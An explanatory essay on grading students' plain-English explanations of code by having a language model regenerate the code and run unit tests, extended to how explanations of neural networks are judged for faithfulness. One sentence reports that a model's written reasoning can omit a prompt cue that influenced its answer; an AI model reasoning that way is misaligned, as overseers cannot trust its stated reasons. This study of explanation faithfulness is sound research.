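# Grading an explanation by regenerating what it explains: from student accounts of code to accounts of AI model behaviour

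## Explaining code, explaining a neural network, and grading by regeneration

One way to test an explanation is to give it to someone who has never seen the thing it explains, ask them to rebuild that thing from the explanation alone, and compare the copy with the original. Some teachers of introductory programming now test students' descriptions of code this way, using a language model (an AI system that writes text and code) to do the rebuilding. Researchers who study neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI, run related tests on descriptions of what a network does. These are all regeneration tests, which grade an explanation by whether a reader, human or machine, can use it to rebuild the thing explained or predict its behaviour.

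The classroom case is the simpler one. Take this Python function, whose names give nothing away:

```python
def f(x):
    y = 0
    for i in range(len(x)):
        if x[i] < x[y]:
            y = i
    return y
```

A Python function takes a list of numbers and returns the position, or index, of the smallest one. Python counts indexes from 0, so for the list [4, 2, 7] the function returns 1. In *How should we ‘Explain in plain English’?*, Fowler, Chen and Zilles (2021) collected student answers about such a function. One answer was “Return the index of the minimum number in given list”, and another was “returns the smallest index in list x”.

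Suppose a programmer who has never seen the function writes code from each answer. The “minimum number” answer leads to something like `return x.index(min(x))`, which finds the smallest value and returns its position. The “smallest index” answer, taken literally, leads to `return 0`, because the smallest index in any list is 0. On [4, 2, 7], the original function and the first version both return 1, but the second returns 0. The answers can be graded by comparing these outputs, without judging either student's English.

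One might check an account of an AI model in the same way. Models explain their own answers, and researchers describe in words what some part of a network does. A reader who has only a good account should be able to predict what the model will do next, or build a substitute that behaves the same way. It is less clear that passing such a test shows the account is true.

### Explain-in-plain-English questions

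In an explain-in-plain-English question, a student sees a piece of code and writes a short description of its purpose. The format became popular after *An Australasian Study of Reading and Comprehension Skills in Novice Programmers* (Whalley, Lister and colleagues, 2006) examined how beginners at several institutions read programs. The study's question showed a loop that checks whether an array is sorted by comparing each number with the next one and setting a flag to false whenever a pair is out of order.

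In the same year, Lister, Simon and colleagues classified 108 students' exam answers to that question in *Not Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, using the SOLO taxonomy (Structure of the Observed Learning Outcome), a five-level scale from general education research. Half of the students gave multistructural answers, which cover the parts of the code, often line by line, without stating what they achieve together. A third gave relational answers, which state the purpose of the whole. Seven of the eight computing educators who answered the same question gave the purpose.

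"Explain" is a vague instruction, and a student who saw the code's purpose may have thought the examiner wanted a line-by-line account. Lister and colleagues had left the wording vague deliberately, and replied that educators given the same wording still described the purpose. That is a fair reply, but it relies on only eight people. *Going SOLO to assess novice programmers* provides better evidence, from 120 exam scripts. Its instruction was less ambiguous, and many students still answered multistructurally. Students also tended to stay at the same level from one question to another, as one would expect if the level reflects how they read code rather than how they interpreted the instruction.

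Teachers like these questions because students have to work out the code's purpose from its lines. Fowler and colleagues interviewed eleven members of the introductory programming research community, who most often cited practice in abstraction as a benefit and thought it would also help students debug and divide a problem into functions. Researchers often place explaining in a loose hierarchy of skills, above tracing (working out by hand what code does for one particular input) and below writing. Fowler and colleagues cite a study in which scores on tracing and reading questions accounted for 46% of the variance in code-writing scores. This correlation doesn't establish whether practice at explaining makes students better at writing code.

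However, few courses use the questions heavily, because marking them is slow and markers disagree. Some interviewees taught very large classes and saw no way to use the exercise at that scale; others had trouble getting their teaching assistants to mark consistently. The experts disagreed too. One student answer described the minimum function step by step: start y at zero, check each index, replace y if the value there is smaller, return y. Every step is right, but the answer never mentions a minimum. One interviewee gave it full marks because it was correct, while others gave it nothing because they thought it defeated the purpose of the question.

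Smith and Zilles (2023), in *Code Generation Based Grading*, describe a course that graded students' explanations of code with a rubric of three criteria, all of which an answer had to meet to earn the mark. The answer must be correct, so a student who writes that a function filters even numbers when it filters odd ones fails. It must be unambiguous, so "filters numbers" is not enough without the condition for filtering. It must also be high-level. For example, the student should write that a function tests whether a number is prime, not that it loops through every smaller number and tries each as a divisor. Even with the rubric, at least two teaching assistants typically marked each answer and reconciled their differences. Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, report that marking time is still a barrier to wider use.

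Earlier automatic graders learned from answers that people had already marked, so every new question needed its own set of marked answers, and students received a mark without a reason. Smith and Zilles proposed having a language model write a function from the student's answer, then using unit tests to decide the mark. A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues; with further training, it can turn a request in English into working code. A unit test is a short piece of code that runs a function on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, as in the check on [4, 2, 7]. Their method, code-generation grading, can also be used as an exercise. In *Explaining Code with a Purpose* (2024), students explain a piece of code to a language model until the model produces functionally equivalent code, meaning code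 that gives the same output as the original for every input in an agreed range.

However, unit tests cover only part of the rubric. Smith, Fowler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Counting the Trees in the Forest* that code-generation grading gives a correct line-by-line answer the same mark as an answer that states the code's purpose.

### What there is to explain in a network

A student at least has readable code to describe. A neural network consists mostly of numbers set by training, which nobody chose individually or labelled with a purpose. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every position in the text (roughly, each word or piece of a word). The list at one layer for one position is called an activation. It holds what the network has computed so far for that position, in a form that people cannot read directly.

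Most language models are transformers, which compute activations partly through components called attention heads. For each position in the text, an attention head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, then combines information from them in proportion to the weights. One head might put nearly all its weight on the previous word, while another might give more weight to earlier occurrences of the current word. Researchers would like to describe such patterns in a sentence or a short program.

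Explanations exist at all of these levels, and a reader could try to regenerate something from each one. A model that has assessed a patient's risk of heart disease can give its reasons, and a reader can use them to predict its answers about other patients. A reader can try to reproduce an attention head's attention weights on new text from a description of the head. Some models describe an activation in words so that a second model can try to reconstruct the activation from the description.

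A teacher understands the function and can see that "smallest index" is wrong, so unit tests mainly save time. Nobody understands a neural network well enough to check an explanation this way. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning, because anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes that a model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers have to rely on proxies, and different proxies rest on different assumptions. A test that compares outputs without relying on human judgment is therefore much more attractive for networks than for homework.

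### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that led to the model's output. To show why the difference matters, they describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may leave the judge worse off than no explanation, because it encourages the judge to trust reasoning the model didn't use.

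An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting random content words in the input when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. They also hold that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and they would rather ask how faithful it is, and where, than look for a single counterexample.

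Their definition is causal, meaning that it concerns what produced the output. Other researchers define faithfulness in terms of prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. In its example, a model assesses two patients for heart disease and gives different answers. The patients differ only in age, so a faithful explanation should mention age.

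Which explanations score best depends on the measure used. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that existing criteria can rank the same explanations in different orders. Sun trained models to do better on one measure of faithfulness and found that the others did not consistently improve. A claim that an explanation is "faithful" therefore conveys little unless readers know what its author means by the word and how they measured it.

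### The argument for grading by regeneration

Behind the classroom method and its relatives for neural networks lies an argument that people seldom write out. It has three premises.

1. Equivalence: passing the tests shows that the rebuilt thing behaves like the original.
2. Credit: the match comes from the explanation and not from the reader.
3. Relevance: an explanation from which a reader can rebuild the behaviour has the quality that the grader is looking for. In a student that quality is comprehension, and in an account of a model it is faithfulness.

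If all three hold, a pass is good evidence that the explanation has the quality in question. Any one can fail while the others hold, and the minimum function can illustrate each failure.

Whether regenerated code counts as equivalent to the original depends on the inputs tested. The code `return 0` agrees with the original on [1, 5, 9] and on every other list whose smallest number comes first, so a teacher who tested only sorted lists would pass the wrong answer. Even the right answer can fail some tests. On an empty list the original returns 0, while `x.index(min(x))` stops with an error. On [4, 2, 7, 2], “the index of the minimum number” doesn't specify which 2 the student means, and a reader could reasonably write code that returns 3 where the original returns 1. None of Fowler and colleagues' interviewees took marks off for that omission. Whoever writes the tests has to decide which inputs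 matter, and that is much harder for a language model, whose input can be almost any text, than for a function on lists.

An explanation can get undeserved credit if the reader corrects its mistakes. A language model trained on thousands of small functions might well guess that a student who wrote “smallest index” meant “index of the smallest number”, and write the right code. The code would then pass the tests, and the student would get the mark for the model's guess. The same problem arises when people predict an AI model's answers. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) notes that it is difficult to ensure that people work from the explanation and not from their own knowledge of the world. A partial remedy is a no-explanation baseline, in which the reader also makes predictions without the explanation and only the improvement counts. Mayne and colleagues base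 their measure on that comparison.

Relevance, the last of the three, is the hardest to check by running more tests. The step-by-step answer about the minimum function would pass them all. Whether it deserves the mark depends on what the mark is for, and teachers disagree about that. About half of Fowler and colleagues' interviewees wanted to grade how well the student understood the code, while the rest wanted to grade how well the student communicated it.

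The difficulty is greater for neural networks. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much research on faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They identified this assumption but did not defend it. The claim that identical predictions imply identical reasoning looks false even for six lines of Python. The original function goes through the list once and stores only a position, whereas `x.index(min(x))` first finds the smallest value and then searches for it. Both return the same answer on any non-empty list of ordinary numbers. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues more generally that many different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of behaviour.

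In the classroom this does no harm. Smith and colleagues' students saw an on-screen note that the generated code could take a different approach as long as it was functionally equivalent. But an account of a model is unfaithful in the causal sense if it describes a procedure the model does not use, however well it predicts the model's behaviour. An account that predicts well can also be incomplete. According to *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model's written reasoning can be detailed enough for an outside observer to reproduce the answer and still omit a cue in the prompt that influenced the model.

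The relevance premise is true almost by definition if faithfulness is meant in the predictive sense, but it needs separate support if faithfulness is meant in the causal sense. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) suggests where that support might come from. It argues that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it, and that a causal explanation, on one established philosophical view, makes claims about what would happen if someone altered the state it describes. Testing those claims requires altering that state inside the network and observing the output, whereas grading by regeneration only compares finished outputs.

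## How student explanations of code are graded by generating code

Grading by regeneration suits short functions well. The teacher knows what the code is for, the original and generated code both run almost instantly, and anyone who doubts a mark can read the generated code to see what went wrong. Human graders have also marked thousands of the same answers, so researchers can compare the method's marks with theirs.

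### From an answer to a mark

Smith and Zilles (2024) describe how code-generation grading works in *Evaluating Large Language Model Code Generation as an Autograding Mechanism*. A program adds the student's description to a fixed instruction to write a function from it, and sends both to GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. The student gets the mark only if the generated function passes every test.

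The fixed instruction has to specify details that are unrelated to the student's explanation. In *Explain in Plain Language Questions with Indic Languages*, Smith, Kumar and Denny (2024) told the model to name the function `foo`, to return a value rather than print it, and to leave out tests and commentary. Without this instruction, a good explanation could fail because the generated code printed its result when the tests expected a returned value.

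The tests also determine what an explanation must cover. If a teacher includes an empty list among the test inputs, students are in effect required to say what the code does with an empty list.

Chance also enters. A setting called temperature controls how often a language model departs from the likeliest continuation of a text. At a temperature of 0 the model should write much the same function every time. At higher settings the same answer can lead to different functions, and a student might fail through an unlucky draw. Smith and Zilles therefore compared three rules:

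- **Single response:** GPT-4 writes one function at temperature 0, and that function decides the mark.
- **Majority vote:** GPT-4 writes five functions at temperature 0.5, and at least three must pass every test.
- **Best of five:** GPT-4 writes five functions at temperature 0.5, and one that passes every test is enough.

The choice of rule could greatly affect whether an ambiguous answer passes. Suppose GPT-4 turns a vague description into the right code 60% of the time, and each attempt is independent of the others. The student would then pass about 68% of the time under majority vote and about 99% of the time under best of five. A later study tried a stricter rule that requires all five functions to pass, under which the same answer would succeed only 8% of the time.

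### Agreement with human graders

Smith and Zilles tried the method on 6,380 answers to 42 questions from past exams in a large introductory Python course in the United States. Teaching assistants had already marked the answers using the rubric that requires an answer to be correct, unambiguous and high-level.

The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa (κ), which allows for the fact that two graders will sometimes agree by luck. If each passes half the answers at random, they will still agree about half the time. Kappa takes the observed agreement, p_o, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, p_e, and divides by the largest improvement on chance that was possible:

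κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two graders each pass half the answers and agree on 79% of them, κ = (0.79 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.58. Smith and Zilles found a κ of 0.57 or 0.58 under all three rules, which researchers conventionally call moderate agreement.

The choice of rule made little difference, so chance variation in the generated code can't explain much of the disagreement. Most answers presumably led to working code nearly every time or almost never. Agreement varied more between questions than between rules, with κ above 0.6 on some questions and below 0.4 on others.

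In most of the disagreements, the method was more lenient than the teaching assistants. One answer described a function that computes an average as dividing the sum by the length. That is what the function does, so code written from the answer passes. The teaching assistants wanted the word "average", or an equivalent, because it shows that the student recognised what the calculation is for.

The problem was worst for functions of one or two lines, because a student who just restates such short code in words has few chances to leave anything out or get it wrong. Smith and Zilles give the example of a function whose only line is `return x % 2 == 0`, where `%` gives the remainder after division. A student might restate the line, writing that it "determines if x mod 2 equals 0", or might give its purpose, writing that it "determines if x is even". Both descriptions lead to the same code.

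The method also rejected some correct explanations. In one case GPT-4 treated a variable named y as the letter "y". If a student wrote that a function counts how often y appears in a string, a model making this mistake would write code that counts the letter "y" and ignores the variable's value. A teaching assistant who could see the original function would know what the student meant.

These results are for a 2023 model, and most later studies used GPT-4o, from 2024. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on this scale with a model from 2025 or 2026. A newer model would probably confuse variables with letters less often. There is no reason to expect it to be stricter about "sum divided by length", because the code it would write from that answer is correct. It might be more lenient overall, since a model that is better at working out what muddled answers meant will produce correct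 code from more of them.

### Other automatic graders

A κ of 0.58 is hard to judge without knowing how well people and other programs do. The main alternative is an older and much simpler method. In *Autograding “Explain in Plain English” questions using NLP*, Fowler, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a separate statistical classifier for each question to predict whether a human would pass an answer, based only on which common words and pairs of adjacent words it contained. They had intended this as a stopgap while they collected data for a more sophisticated method, and were surprised by how well it worked. On two exams, its grades matched the researchers' own on 89% and 87% of answers.

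For comparison, eight teaching assistants marked a sample of answers from the second exam. Their accuracy ranged from 66% to 93%, and their κ from 0.38 to 0.83; the classifier's κ was 0.72. Four of the assistants had received half an hour of training and four only five minutes, but the groups were too small to show whether training made a difference. Code-generation grading, with a κ of 0.58, would have ranked below seven of the eight assistants, though this comparison is rough because the answers, the questions and the people who set the reference marks were different.

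The classifier makes different mistakes from code generation. It wrongly failed "returns the largest variable", but accepted such answers once the researchers changed "variable" to "number", apparently because few correct answers in its training data used "variable". It also tended to pass answers that contained the right keywords, even when the word order made them wrong. A grader that largely ignores word order is likely to confuse "the index of the smallest number" with "the smallest index". Code generation can catch that error if the model follows the student's wording exactly.

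The classifier also takes a lot of work to set up. The version used on the exams was trained on 500 to 600 marked answers per question, although its accuracy stopped improving at around 350. Code-generation grading needs only a handful of tests, which programming teachers already know how to write.

*Evaluating AI models for Autograding Explain in Plain English Questions*, published in December 2025, compared both methods and several others on 3,064 student answers to 17 questions. Most of the graders were 86–88% accurate. *Strategies and exercises for assessing code writing and reading ability at scale* (Fowler, 2024) describes that level of accuracy as comparable to the average teaching assistant's. The most accurate grader was a classifier that used a language model's numerical representations of the answers. Showing GPT-4 a few marked examples and then asking it to mark answers directly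 took the least human effort. Grading by code generation was slightly more lenient than the other methods.

A teacher therefore has little reason to choose code generation over the alternatives for its accuracy. Its advantage is that students see the function generated from their explanation and the inputs on which it failed. When the researchers piloted the graders in a Python course for students majoring in other subjects, students viewed all of them similarly but liked code generation the most.

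### What happened in courses

*Explaining Code with a Purpose* reports the largest classroom trial, held in 2023 in a first-year course with 889 engineering students at the University of Auckland. Students explained eight short functions across two lab sessions by completing a prompt that began "Create a function foo that…". After each attempt they saw the generated code and the test results. They could try each task up to 20 times without penalty, and the tasks counted for about 1% of the final mark.

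Between 96.3% and 99.8% of students completed each task, usually in one or two attempts. Students had 20 attempts without penalty and could see the results, so an eventual pass is not much evidence about a student. Someone could keep changing words until the tests passed. When the tasks are used for practice, though, this rewording may be the purpose. One student noticed that "small changes in wording had a large impact on the code".

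Passing answers varied widely in length and detail. To describe a function that counts even numbers, one student wrote "find how many numbers divisible by 2", while another wrote well over a hundred words about the loop, its counter and the remainder test, and mentioned the count of even numbers only at the end. One passing answer about reversing a string contained "Here's a breakdown of how the code works", a phrase typical of chatbots. The paper takes such phrases as evidence that a language model wrote some of the answers. In that case, one model explained the code, another rebuilt it, and the student did little more than copy and paste. The tests can't detect this, though supervised exams can prevent it.

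Most students liked the exercise. They found it novel, many said it helped them understand code, and they generally agreed that it evaluated comprehension accurately. Some doubted it would work on more complex code, and others thought it would do little for their ability to write programs. A known fault in the grading was that the same prompt could produce correct code one time and incorrect code another.

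#### Answers in other languages

Six of the successful submissions in Auckland were in Chinese, although nobody had designed the grader for Chinese. Grading by generating code requires only a model that can interpret the language, whereas a classifier like the one from 2021 would need new marked answers for each language.

Smith, Kumar and Denny tested this method in India. They asked computer science teachers to translate English descriptions of 11 functions into ten Indian languages, using descriptions that had already led to correct code. GPT-4o then wrote code from the translations. In seven of the languages, at least 75% of the translations produced correct code, though some of those figures are based on very few answers. Among the three languages with the most data, the pass rate was 83.6% for Hindi, 70.1% for Telugu and 60.4% for Tamil. For a function that adds up the even numbers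 in a two-dimensional list, only 28.9% of the Tamil translations passed.

Nobody checked the translations individually, so some failures may come from the translators and not from GPT-4o. The teachers also wrote in Latin script, which may not be how a student would choose to write Tamil. Still, every translation started from a description that had passed in English, so a student who understood the code just as well could lose the mark because of the language they explained it in.

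The team also gave eight questions to 72 students in an online programming course, asking them to answer half in English and half in their mother tongue. On the mother-tongue questions, 78.8% of final answers were still in English. Purely English answers succeeded 95.9% of the time, compared with 80% for answers wholly or partly in another language. Several students said they discussed technical subjects only in English, and a few could speak their mother tongue but not write it. Others blamed the model, including one who reported that it failed to convert *sahi* and *galat*, Hindi for "right" and "wrong", into true and false. The gap in success rates could reflect the model's weakness, the students' unfamiliarity with technical writing in those languages, or differences between the students who chose each option.

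#### Whether students trust the grader

Students have often distrusted automatic graders, partly because they mistakenly believed things about them, such as that the graders only search for keywords. Orgill and colleagues tested whether explaining the grader would help. They randomly assigned 81 students to receive information about the grader and 74 to receive none. The first group read that the grader's developers had used real student answers, that it was about as accurate as human graders, and that it judged an answer's overall meaning. They also saw the grader's past accuracy on each question.

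Informed students rated the grader's accuracy at 0.90 on average, on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.59 in the other group (p = 0.03). This result is fairly weak evidence because it was the only one of nine survey comparisons with p < 0.05. Informed students were no more willing to let the grader mark their exams, with an average of 0.78 compared with 0.84 in the other group, a difference well within chance. Both groups were almost exactly neutral on average about whether they would rather wait a week for a human's feedback.

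In this study, GPT-4 graded answers directly rather than by generating code from them. Students most often faulted it for being too strict, and one complained of "getting marked off for missing one word in my answer". Students who are told how accurate a grader has been still have to take its individual verdicts on trust. With code generation, a student who disagrees can check whether the generated function is a fair reading of the answer, which gives them something more definite to argue with.

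### Reciting the code

An accurate and well-liked grader could still be measuring the wrong thing. In the classroom, the relevance premise is that a student whose explanation regenerates the code has understood the code. "Sum divided by length" is a mild counterexample. A more extreme one is a student who copies the code into the answer box, or reads it out symbol by symbol, and the model turns it back into code.

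*Explaining Code with a Purpose* provides the best evidence on how much this matters. Two researchers classified 1,600 of the Auckland prompts, 200 for each function, on the SOLO scale. They added a category, direct recitation, for answers that repeated the code line by line or copied parts of it without showing any understanding. Answers that contained misconceptions or left out parts of the code almost always failed. The great majority of relational answers, which state the code's purpose, passed. Multistructural answers and recitations passed only modestly more often than they failed.

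So the method responds to the level of an explanation, although no step checks for it. The paper suggests that line-by-line answers tend to leave out details or contain ambiguities that a human grader would forgive but that lead the model to the wrong code. A purpose is also a more robust instruction, because a model asked for the average can fill in the details itself, while a model given six steps needs all of them to be right.

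A student who clearly states the code's purpose will very probably pass, but it is also possible to pass without stating the purpose or knowing it.

A multistructural answer, which correctly describes code line by line, still shows some understanding, because the student has to know what a loop does and what `%` means to put them into words. An answer that just copies the code shows hardly any. But tracing exercises already test whether students can follow individual lines, and a computer can mark those by checking the output.

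Limiting the length of answers is the easiest remedy, and Smith and Zilles suggest it for longer functions. The second Auckland lab capped answers at about 250 characters, and a larger share of them were relational than in the first lab. The cap removed the few extremely long answers but left the median length about the same. It is unclear how much of the increase in relational answers the cap caused, because the students had also had two more weeks of the course and may have learned from the first lab that stating the purpose worked better.

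#### Counting the parts of an answer

A more direct approach measures level separately. In *Counting the Trees in the Forest*, Smith and colleagues had GPT-4o divide each student's answer into phrases and match each phrase to the lines of code it describes. An answer that states the purpose should match the whole function as one segment, while a line-by-line answer should break into many. GPT-4o is given the code, the student's answer and two worked examples, one of each kind. The program then counts the segments and labels the answer multistructural if the count exceeds a threshold.

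The researchers compared these labels with human classifications of answers from the Auckland course. With a threshold of one segment, the program agreed with people on only 68% of answers (κ = 0.30). Agreement was low because the course had told students to describe the function's inputs, to avoid ambiguity for the model, and GPT-4o treated phrases such as "takes an array and its length" as separate segments. When the researchers discarded segments that matched only the line defining the function, agreement rose to 81% (κ = 0.61).

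They could have reached the same figures without the correction. A threshold of two segments gave 81% and 0.61 from the start, because it allowed one segment for the inputs and one for the purpose. The method is limited by the overlap in segment counts between the two kinds of answer, which means no threshold separates them cleanly.

Some of that overlap probably comes from thorough students. For example, a complete explanation of a function that returns the position of the first zero in a list, or −1 if there is none, has to mention the −1. According to the paper, the program would probably count that as an extra segment. In the study of the Auckland prompts, an answer also counted as relational if it went through the steps and then summed up the purpose. Counting segments would probably put that answer with the line-by-line ones.

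Smith and colleagues propose using the count mainly for feedback. A student could see a bar showing how many segments the answer fell into, or a coloured display linking each phrase to its lines of code. They caution that the coloured display would require checking whether the links match how people would divide the answers, which nobody has yet done. The bar seems a reasonable way to nudge a student from five segments towards one or two, but about one label in five differs from the human one, so the count is a poor basis for deducting marks.

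Measuring level this way also means that this part of the mark no longer uses regeneration. The segment counter runs no code and assesses the student's text directly, much as a human grader would.

#### Asking for a function name

Another remedy is to ask a question that leaves no room for reciting the code. In 2008, Sheard and colleagues suggested in *Going SOLO to assess novice programmers* that students could name a function instead of describing it. Smith, Fowler and colleagues (2025) tried this on a final exam in *ReDefining Code Comprehension*. Each of 366 students saw one of four functions and had up to three attempts to give it a valid Python name of no more than ten words. GPT-4o wrote a function from the name and the parameters and assumptions in the question, and the student's result depended on whether that function passed the tests.

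Line-by-line answers almost disappeared from the 647 names that students submitted. Nearly all the names that properly stated the code's purpose, such as `get_values_under_threshold`, passed. The questions also separated stronger students from weaker ones at least moderately well, and often very well.

But the shorter the answer, the more detail GPT-4o had to fill in. One function took a list of strings and a number n, and counted the strings of length n. The name `count_strings` passed, although it leaves out which strings to count. So did `count_same_length`, which leaves out what is being counted and what the length should match. Few sensible functions that take a list of strings and a whole number would fit either name, and GPT-4o generated the right one. It also generated the right code from `find_distance_to_zero`, a student's name for a function that replaces each number in a list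 with its absolute value.

To make guessing harder, the researchers regraded the names under the all-five rule. Fewer vare names passed, and almost no good ones failed. `count_strings` failed under this rule, but `count_same_length` still passed. The model may generate the same program every time from an answer that a person could read in several ways, and in that case repetition doesn't reveal the ambiguity. The stricter rule also made the questions harder and made three of them somewhat worse at separating strong students from weak ones.

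According to the study, GPT-4o ran at temperature 0 to make its output deterministic. If the five repeated functions were also generated at temperature 0, they should have been nearly identical, yet requiring all five to pass changed some marks. A single response at temperature 0 may therefore be less repeatable than Smith and Zilles assumed.

Some of the apparent leniency may reflect how strictly the humans graded. The two researchers who classified the names judged them without the parameters, and they concede that their standard was arguably as harsh as it could be. On its own, `count_strings` could describe a function that counts the strings in a list of mixed items. It is a more reasonable answer when the parameters are known to be a list of strings and an integer, as they were to GPT-4o.

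Correct understanding can also be hard to fit into a name. Students did by far the worst on the absolute-value function, which changes the original list and returns nothing. Wrong answers greatly outnumbered right ones. A model given an ordinary name such as `absolute_values` might well write a function that returns a new list, which would fail tests that check whether the original list changed. The study doesn't examine this explanation, but if it is right, some students lost marks for leaving out a detail that few programmers would put in a name.

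### When leniency is acceptable

Teachers disagree about what the mark is for, so no single standard will suit them all. Many may not mind giving the mark for "x mod 2 equals 0". Smith and Zilles recommend their method for courses that put less weight on high-level descriptions, and in such a course the lenient marks are not errors.

The case for this kind of grading is stronger if the skill being taught is giving instructions to an AI system. *Commenting with Copilot* (2026) describes feedback from generated code as a link between understanding code and writing prompts. A prompt succeeds if it produces the intended program, so passing the tests is the goal, and a step-by-step prompt is good if it works.

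When teachers want students to see the purpose of code, lenient grading can do harm that students are unlikely to report. In 2023 Li and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into an automatic grader. According to Orgill and colleagues, wrongly passing students harmed their learning because they were less likely to suspect a mistake when the grader said they were right, while wrongly failing students harmed only some of them. Students whose good answers fail have a reason to look at the generated code and complain, but those who pass by reciting the code have no reason to change their approach. A teacher could reduce that risk by using the tests to check correctness and having a person read only the answers that pass.

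## What passing the tests shows about equivalence

A teacher who uses tests to check correctness relies on the equivalence premise, that code which passes the tests behaves like the original. A short function, adapted from one that Smith and Zilles discuss, can show how this goes wrong:

```python
def foo(x, y):
    for item in x:
        if item == y:
            return y
    return -1
```

The function searches the list x for the value y. It returns y if y is in the list and −1 otherwise. Search functions often return a position, so a student reading quickly might write "returns the position of y in x, or -1". That explanation is wrong, but it would pass a carelessly written set of tests.

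### Functional equivalence

Two programs P and Q are functionally equivalent over a set of inputs D if P(d) = Q(d) for every input d in D. Stopping with an error and running forever both count as outputs here. *EquiBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models reason about code, uses the strictest version of this definition, in which D contains all possible inputs.

Equivalent programs can have very different text. *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that infinitely many programs define each function. For instance, the body of `foo` could be the single line `return y if y in x else -1`. Equivalent programs can also use different algorithms, as the loop and `x.index(min(x))` did for the minimum function.

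Whether the two programs are equivalent depends on the choice of D. They are equivalent over lists of whole numbers but not over all Python lists, because Python has a special value called nan ("not a number") that does not equal itself. If y is nan and the same nan is in the list, the loop in `foo` finds no match and returns −1. The one-line version returns nan, because Python's `in` also counts an item as a match if it is the very same object.

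### Why graders rely on tests

No program can decide equivalence correctly for every pair of programs. Suppose one could. Take any program A and any input a, and write a new function that runs A on a, ignores the result, and then does what `foo` does. This new function is equivalent to `foo` exactly when A stops on a, so the equivalence checker could tell whether any program stops on any input. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it in general. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a much broader result, which implies that a program can decide a property of what programs compute only if every program has that property or none does.

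Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof for a particular pair of programs. If D is finite and both programs always stop, a computer could try every input, but this is rarely practical. A program that searches a list of two 32-bit whole numbers for a third has about 8 × 10²⁸ possible inputs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 2.5 trillion years.

Graders test for equivalence on a sample of inputs. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) had language models describe code and then rewrite it from the description. They used unit tests as a stand-in for equivalence because proving it is hard in practice. A single mismatch shows that two programs are not equivalent, but programs that match on every test may still differ on other inputs.

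### The tests decide what an explanation must mention

A programmer working from the wrong explanation of `foo` might write `return x.index(y) if y in x else -1`. Every number in the list [0, 1, 2] equals its index, so this code will pass any test that uses that list.

| Call | Original | Code from "position" |
|---|---|---|
| `foo([0, 1, 2], 0)` | 0 | 0 |
| `foo([0, 1, 2], 2)` | 2 | 2 |
| `foo([0, 1, 2], 9)` | −1 | −1 |
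| `foo([5, 7], 7)` | 7 | 1 |

More tests on the same list would not help. Checking code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run, would not help either, because the second and third calls in the table already run every line of `foo`.

Mutation testing is more demanding. It makes small changes to the original program and measures the share of altered versions, called mutants, that fail at least one test. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) uses this share to grade test suites that AI agents write. A mutant of `foo` that returns the position would pass every test on [0, 1, 2], so the teacher would know to add another list. Some mutants pass every possible test because the change doesn't affect the program's behaviour. For example, replacing `return y` with `return item` makes no difference because the two are equal whenever the function reaches that line.

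If every test looks for a number that is in the list, "returns y" earns the mark. To pass the call with 9, students must mention −1, and to pass `foo([5, 7], 7)`, they must distinguish the value from its position. Smith and Zilles count this control over students' answers as an advantage of the method, and it is one when the teacher uses it deliberately. But a teacher who picks [0, 1, 2] because it is easy to type also makes "position" an acceptable answer, probably without noticing.

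### How often wrong code passes

Researchers have measured this most carefully on coding benchmarks, where a model writes a program and hidden tests check it. The best-known early study, *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023), examined HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. One task is to return the sorted common elements of two lists. ChatGPT's program passed every test for this task, even though it sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, which does not preserve order.

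Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 30 inputs per task, then altered those inputs automatically to produce many more. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% on the expanded tests, which averaged 764.1 per task. They also found 18 faults in the benchmark's reference solutions.

Tests for larger programs can be weaker still. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from real Python projects and uses tests that the projects' developers wrote to check their own fixes. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened these tests and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions that had passed, about 20%. The top agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. One task involved passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so 25 solutions passed without converting other kinds of value to text. This is the [0, 1, 2] problem again, although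 it is debatable whether a numeric password belongs in D.

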